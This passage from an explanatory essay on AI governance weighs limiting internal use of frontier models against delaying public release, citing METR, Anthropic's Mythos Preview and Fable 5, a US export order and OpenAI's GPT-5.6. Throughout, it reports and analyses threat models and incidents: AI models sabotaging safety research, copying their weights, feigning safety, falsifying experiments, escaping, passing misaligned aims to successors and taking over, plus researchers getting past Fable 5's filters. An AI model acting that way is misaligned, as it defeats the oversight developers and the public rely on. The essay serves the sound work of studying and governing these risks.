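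OpenAI keeps considerable control under the terms. It may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

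Britain's AI Security Institute is also working with developers on shared technical practices, partly because risks now arise while companies are still building their models. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose requirements, so the results will depend on whether companies cooperate.

For a project like the one with 50 copies, an outsider would learn most from a list of the model's permissions, the number of experiments, the share of experiments that people reviewed, and the time staff took to stop a job after an alarm. A company could publish all of these without revealing how its monitors work. It could also report how many planted faults its reviewers missed, and it would be harder to make that number look good just by running fewer copies.

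## Limiting internal use compared with delaying public release

The safety team's limits apply to research copies and don't change customers' access. A company or a government can do the reverse by delaying a model's release or withdrawing a model already on sale. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic and the US government restricted public access to leading models three times. Each time they were worried mainly about attackers, and none of the decisions limited what a model could access on its developer's own systems.

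### Dangers that exist before release

In January 2025, many AI companies' safety policies centred on testing a model shortly before public release. METR objected in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this treats AI like a car or a medical device, which mainly endangers its users. A powerful model could harm other people while it is still inside the company. Besides theft and misuse by employees, METR described agents that might sabotage research, copy their own weights or persuade people to help them, perhaps even during training. A test just before release would come too late to prevent these harms.

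METR also pointed out that some decisions are easier to reverse than others. A company can stop outsiders from misusing its model by ending their access, and can stop harm from internal use by ending that use. But someone could steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them, so it would have to guard them even after withdrawing the model from customers and staff.

METR wanted companies to test models before widespread internal use, monitor that use and tell the public more about unreleased models. Three months later, Stix and colleagues proposed tests for scheming before internal use, rules about which employees could use a system and for what, and a board inside each company to oversee these decisions. Some of this has since become law or company practice. California's and New York's laws require safety plans that cover internal use, and OpenAI now reviews a model before its staff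 start using it for everyday work.

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour test before internal release in February 2026, for Mythos Preview. During the test, the model had no access to tools that let it act on internal systems, while a small group ran about a dozen assessments. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and tried to get the model to steal weights, which it refused to do. Anthropic found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and opened the model to its staff. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use, when Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. Anthropic thinks the test put too little pressure on the model in long sessions, where the worst failures are rare, and that such a small group could not reproduce the variety of ordinary internal use.

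Delaying the public release could not have prevented those incidents, because they happened among staff. A slower start inside the company might have prevented some of them.

### Mythos Preview and the case for delay

The best argument for delaying a release is that the model would give attackers an ability they don't already have. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz thought that selling it to anyone with a credit card would have let attackers into essentially all the software on Earth. He contrasted this with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a much weaker model, when the company did not know what the model could do and was being careful on principle.

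Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes this as a head start for defenders. A head start can have lasting benefits because attackers can't exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the decision for a similar reason.

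Anthropic says its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. It says the limited release reduced the risks of misuse, manipulation and sycophancy. All three arise between a model and its users. Anthropic does not list sabotage of its research among these risks, and its staff were using the model for research throughout.

Customers got a model of this class on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did. It was Claude Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5. If filters work well enough, a company can release a model to the public and still prevent attackers from using a particular ability.

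### The June order and GPT-5.6

Three days later, a US Commerce Department order required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off all customers from both models. This is the closest real case to withdrawing the engineer's model, since Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

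The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic then tested how much the researchers' method would add to what attackers could already do. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate an attack on one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the withdrawal removed little of the risk that had prompted it. The engineer's objection that a restriction achieves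 little if people can get the same thing elsewhere would then apply to the public version too. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and its tests covered only the reported method, while someone might have found a more harmful one while the model was on sale.

At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government with concerns about the order, according to The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026). Lawyers also questioned its basis. The Commerce Department had said in published opinions that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

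On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. It had added a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

The order did affect internal use, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees until the second letter exempted them for Mythos 5. But it applied to people based on their nationality and did not limit the models' permissions, so under its terms an American employee could still have given a copy of a model access to training code or safety tests.

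OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a similar but milder restriction. On 26 June, OpenAI offered it only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the government had asked for this, and objects to making it the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. OpenAI released the model broadly 13 days later, on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with officials.

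OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what the government did to Anthropic.

During those 13 days, the Hugging Face incident was developing inside OpenAI. Most of the intrusion came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so delaying a public launch would not have stopped it.

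Government reviews may now cover some internal use. The administration finished a review framework in August but kept it secret, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unclear which models the framework covered. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026), citing unnamed sources who spoke to Axios, reports that a company's employees also face limits on using a new model during the 30-day review. If so, the review comes closer to what METR asked for than the June order did. But outsiders cannot check whether the limits apply to alignment research or how strict they are.

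### The case against delay

*Beware delaying public deployment* appeared in late June, while the restrictions on all these models were still in force. It argues that well-meant delays may be making AI more dangerous. The argument concerns a future model that is able to do AI research by itself, and it has four steps:

1. The company's staff use the model for AI research before the public can use it, and the model builds a more capable successor.
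2. If the model has dangerous aims, or secretly serves a few people, it can give the successor the same aims. The cycle may repeat several times.
3. A successor eventually becomes able to take over, and does so after the company releases it. The harm happens in public, but its cause lies in the earlier internal use.
4. Delaying each release does nothing about that cause. It also leaves outsiders with older models, so they understand less about what is coming and have less time to respond.

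The essay therefore recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

According to the essay, a plan to catch the dangerous successor in tests and never release it is very unlikely to work. A model that capable might pretend to be safe or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Competition would push the company to release such a useful product, and if the company refused, the model might escape or someone might steal it.

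The fourth step depends on how quickly the company improves its models. Suppose it produces a clearly better model every three months and releases each one six months after its staff get it. The public is then always two models behind. If AI speeds up the research so that a better model arrives every month, the same delay leaves the public six models behind. Pausing development during the delay would stop the gap from growing, so the essay's position allows for a delay on that condition. An earlier essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), includes a guess that the public typically heard of a new ability three to nine months after it first existed.

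A wide gap also prevents safety researchers outside the company from studying its best model or using it in their own work, and it gives the few people who can use the model power over everyone else. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that giving access to selected partners recovers few of the benefits of a full release. Project Glasswing supports this view. Anthropic's terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work, so they could fix their software but had little opportunity to learn how the model would behave as an alignment researcher.

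The essay treats misuse as a serious objection and acknowledges that holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. It describes the effect over roughly one to five years as unclear, because public use teaches people what models can do and lets more defenders use them. In the longer run, it argues, delay is probably harmful, because the worst weapons may then be ones that future AI invents, and protection against them would depend on how well society had handled AI in general.

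Biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often make the same requests, so refusing them hinders defenders too.

A company could try to keep defenders permanently ahead by always releasing its models late. According to the essay, this is possible but expensive and fragile, because a single large jump in what the public can use might catch society less prepared than a series of small ones. Plausibly the largest drawback of early release, according to the essay, is that rival developers can use a public model to speed up their own AI research. The essay's guess is still that early release is better on balance.

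One argument for releasing Mythos Preview soon after training is that the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That may be true, but Anthropic was also trying to prevent lesser harms that were much more likely, such as break-ins at companies that had not yet fixed their software. The evidence for those harms was a list of real flaws, whereas the argument about the gap between internal and public access depends on a forecast of how AI research will go. A short delay while defenders fix known flaws therefore seems justified. An open-ended delay is harder to defend if the company uses the model to build the next one in the meantime.

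The essay goes further for models that can nearly automate AI research, and suggests that a company release them to the public before using them for internal research. Customers would then encounter a new model's faults where less is at stake. Mythos Preview is a reason for caution. Its early versions behaved worst during internal use that Anthropic was monitoring, and many customers would not have monitored them as closely. Starting with a few well-monitored copies in a sealed workspace would also keep the stakes low, without making customers the first to find the faults.

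### When the model is already on sale

The engineer's company has already released the model to the public, so there is no gap between internal and public access until the company trains a successor model. The company could still withdraw the current model, as Anthropic did in June, or limit the copies used for research.

| Harm | Withdrawing the public version | Limiting the research copies |
|---|---|---|
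| Criminals or spies misuse the service | Falls, unless they switch to a similar model | No change |
| Customers' agents cause accidents | Falls, unless customers switch to a similar model | No change |
| Employees misuse the model | No change | Falls only if fewer employees have access |
| The model sabotages safety research or corrupts its successor | No change | Falls, depending on the copies' tasks and permissions |
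| The model steals weights or starts a rogue deployment | No change | Falls for the research copies, but not for the programmers' copies |
| Outsiders steal the weights | No change while the company keeps them | No change, unless fewer people and machines can reach them |

Withdrawing the model mainly reduces misuse and accidents, by an amount that depends on what else people can use. In the earlier example, external use caused 10 units of expected harm, and limiting the internal copies prevented 0.8 units. If people who lost access then did 60% as much harm with a rival's model, withdrawal would prevent 4 units. Doing both would prevent 4.8 units because the two measures reduce different harms.

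Withdrawing the public version would have side effects that this calculation leaves out. The company would lose its customers' reports of strange behaviour, which are some of its best evidence about common faults. Withdrawal would also free up computing power, which could increase the internal risk if the company used it for research copies.

The choice should depend on what has gone wrong. If someone finds a way past the public filters, the company should fix the filters or withdraw the model, because limiting research copies would not help. If a research copy falsifies an experiment, the company should stop the alignment project and check its results, which cutting off customers would not correct. But if the investigation finds that the cause is a dangerous tendency in the weights, customers' copies have it too, and the company may need to restrict both internal and public use.
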